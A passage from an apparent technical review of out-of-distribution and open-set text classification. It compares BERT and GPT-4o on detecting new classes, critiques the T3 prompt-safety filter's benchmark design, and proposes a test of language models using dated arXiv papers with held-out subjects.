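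Energy keeps the overall level of the class scores, which softmax discards. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give an energy of about −2.5, and scores of −8, −9, −10 and −10 give about 7.5, so only the second text looks unfamiliar.

Costache and colleagues compared this method with GPT-4o on French and Turkish, using only the first test set because of the cost. They gave GPT-4o the texts and the four known classes and asked it to name any others. In a separate prompt, they then asked it to classify each text using the resulting list.

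| Overall accuracy, first test set | French | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, which never predicts a new class | 34.0% | 51.8% |
| BERT with the discovery method | 88.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 45.4% |

The researchers conclude that their smaller models beat GPT-4o, but in Turkish both did worse than the classifier that ignores new classes. The discovery method was right about only 10% of the Turkish texts from new classes, compared with 86% in French. By the third test set, the French figure had fallen to 29%. The fixed 15% may be part of the problem. BERT's accuracies imply that new classes make up about 65% of the French texts in the first test set, so the method has to learn them from a small sample.

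In Turkish, GPT-4o immediately proposed nearly all the dataset's original labels, including some that had not yet appeared in the test texts, and in French it proposed too many classes. The researchers suspect that it relied on its pretraining instead of on the texts. It may have seen the dataset, or it may simply know which sections a newspaper usually has. Either way, correct names are weak evidence that it discovered the classes from the texts. The comparison covers two languages, one stage and a model from 2024, so it provides little evidence of what current models could do.

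### Treating unsafe prompts as unfamiliar

Ganguly and colleagues use OOD detection to keep harmful prompts away from a language model. Their system, Trust The Typical (T3), learns only from safe prompts (about 40,000) and flags anything too far from them. Most safety filters instead learn from examples of harmful text.

T3 runs each prompt through three text encoders. For each encoder, it computes four features from the prompt's nearest neighbours, such as whether the prompt lies within the neighbourhood of any safe example and how many such neighbourhoods contain it. It fits a model to the 12 numbers from safe prompts and flags prompts whose numbers are improbable under that model.

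The table gives the percentage of safe prompts that each system flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones, so lower is better. T3 is the version that uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples.

| Harmful texts | T3 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson, hate speech on Twitter | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
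| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
| BeaverTails, harmful questions | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |

Ganguly and colleagues describe the OffensEval result as a 37-fold reduction over the best baseline, but they compare it with DuoGuard's 75.2%. The reduction is about 26-fold against Perspective API, Google's commercial service, and there is no reduction on Civil Comments.

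The choice of data raises a more serious problem. The safe examples are instructions for chatbots, while the offensive ones in the first two rows are tweets. A detector could separate them just by telling tweets from instructions, and it might then flag harmless tweets too. T3's weak results on BeaverTails fit this explanation, because harmful questions can look much like ordinary ones. Since the domain and the content change together, the experiment cannot show which of them the detector responds to. Adding harmless tweets to the safe examples would help settle this.

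T3 performed well on most benchmarks with only 500 safe examples, and it slowed text generation by at most about 6% when it checked the output every 20 tokens. But a harmful request can be phrased in ordinary language, so typical text is not necessarily safe, just as unfamiliar wording does not necessarily indicate a new class.

### A test that changes the domain and the classes

| Work | What changes between familiar and test data |
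|---|---|
| Sali and Toraman | Classes |
| Grote and colleagues | Classes |
| *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* | At least the classes |
| *Beyond the Known* (UnLLM) | Classes |
| Costache and colleagues (MOSLD-Bench) | Classes, in three stages |
| Hofmann and colleagues (AP-OOD) | Domain |
| Ganguly and colleagues (T3) | Domain and content together, with no class list |

*Towards Unsupervised Open-Set Graph Domain Adaptation via Dual Reprogramming* (2025) comes closer to the full problem. It changes both the domain and the classes in networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other, and measures the H-score. In one experiment, adding explanations written by a language model to the papers' titles and abstracts improved the average H-score of the methods tested. The language model only supplied extra text, though, and other methods did the adapting and rejecting.

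A test of a language model itself could combine dated text with held-out classes as follows:

1. Choose a stream of labelled, dated texts, such as new papers on arXiv with their main subject. Take some from well before the end of the model's training data and some from at least a few months after it, since published cutoff dates are approximate.
2. Fix a list of, say, 12 subjects and hold out four of them. Include the held-out subjects in both periods, so that the date and the class vary independently. Repeat this with several random splits and with one that separates closely related subjects.
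3. Give the model the eight remaining names and the option "unknown", with a wording chosen in advance. This prompt-only baseline uses no target data. Run it again without "unknown" to find out how many of the rejected texts the model would have labelled correctly.
4. Compare it with methods that use more information on the same model: labelled source examples in the prompt, distances between vectors, likelihood ratios, training on changing lists, and adaptation to a separate set of unlabelled recent texts.
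5. Report the accuracy on common classes and on held-out classes for each period, with false rejections and misidentifications listed separately.

About 1,000 texts in each of the four groups would keep the margin of error to roughly three points either way. Three invented results show how to read the outcome:

| Result | Common classes, before → after cutoff | Held-out classes, before → after cutoff | H-score, before → after cutoff |
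|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% → 86% | 90% → 89% | 89.0 → 87.5 |
| B | 88% → 86% | 62% → 61% | 72.7 → 71.4 |
| C | 88% → 70% | 62% → 80% | 72.7 → 74.7 |

Result A would support the obsolescence argument, especially if the more elaborate methods barely improved on it. In result B, the model handles new text but often accepts texts from classes not on its list, so pretraining has dealt with the domain gap but not the category gap. In result C, the model rejects texts with new wording as well as texts from new classes. Its H-score rises by two points even though its accuracy on the transferable texts falls by 18 points, so the H-score alone would not reveal the failure.

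As with the *HuffPost* headlines, running a second model with a later cutoff on the same texts would help separate the effects of the first model's age from those of the later papers' difficulty.

The arXiv subject names are public, so a model may have memorised which names are missing from the list. A second version of the test could use categories that the researchers define and never publish. It could also include a small group of papers on topics that did not exist before the cutoff. These papers have no earlier counterpart for comparison, but they are the closest equivalent to the COVID-19 headlines of 2020.
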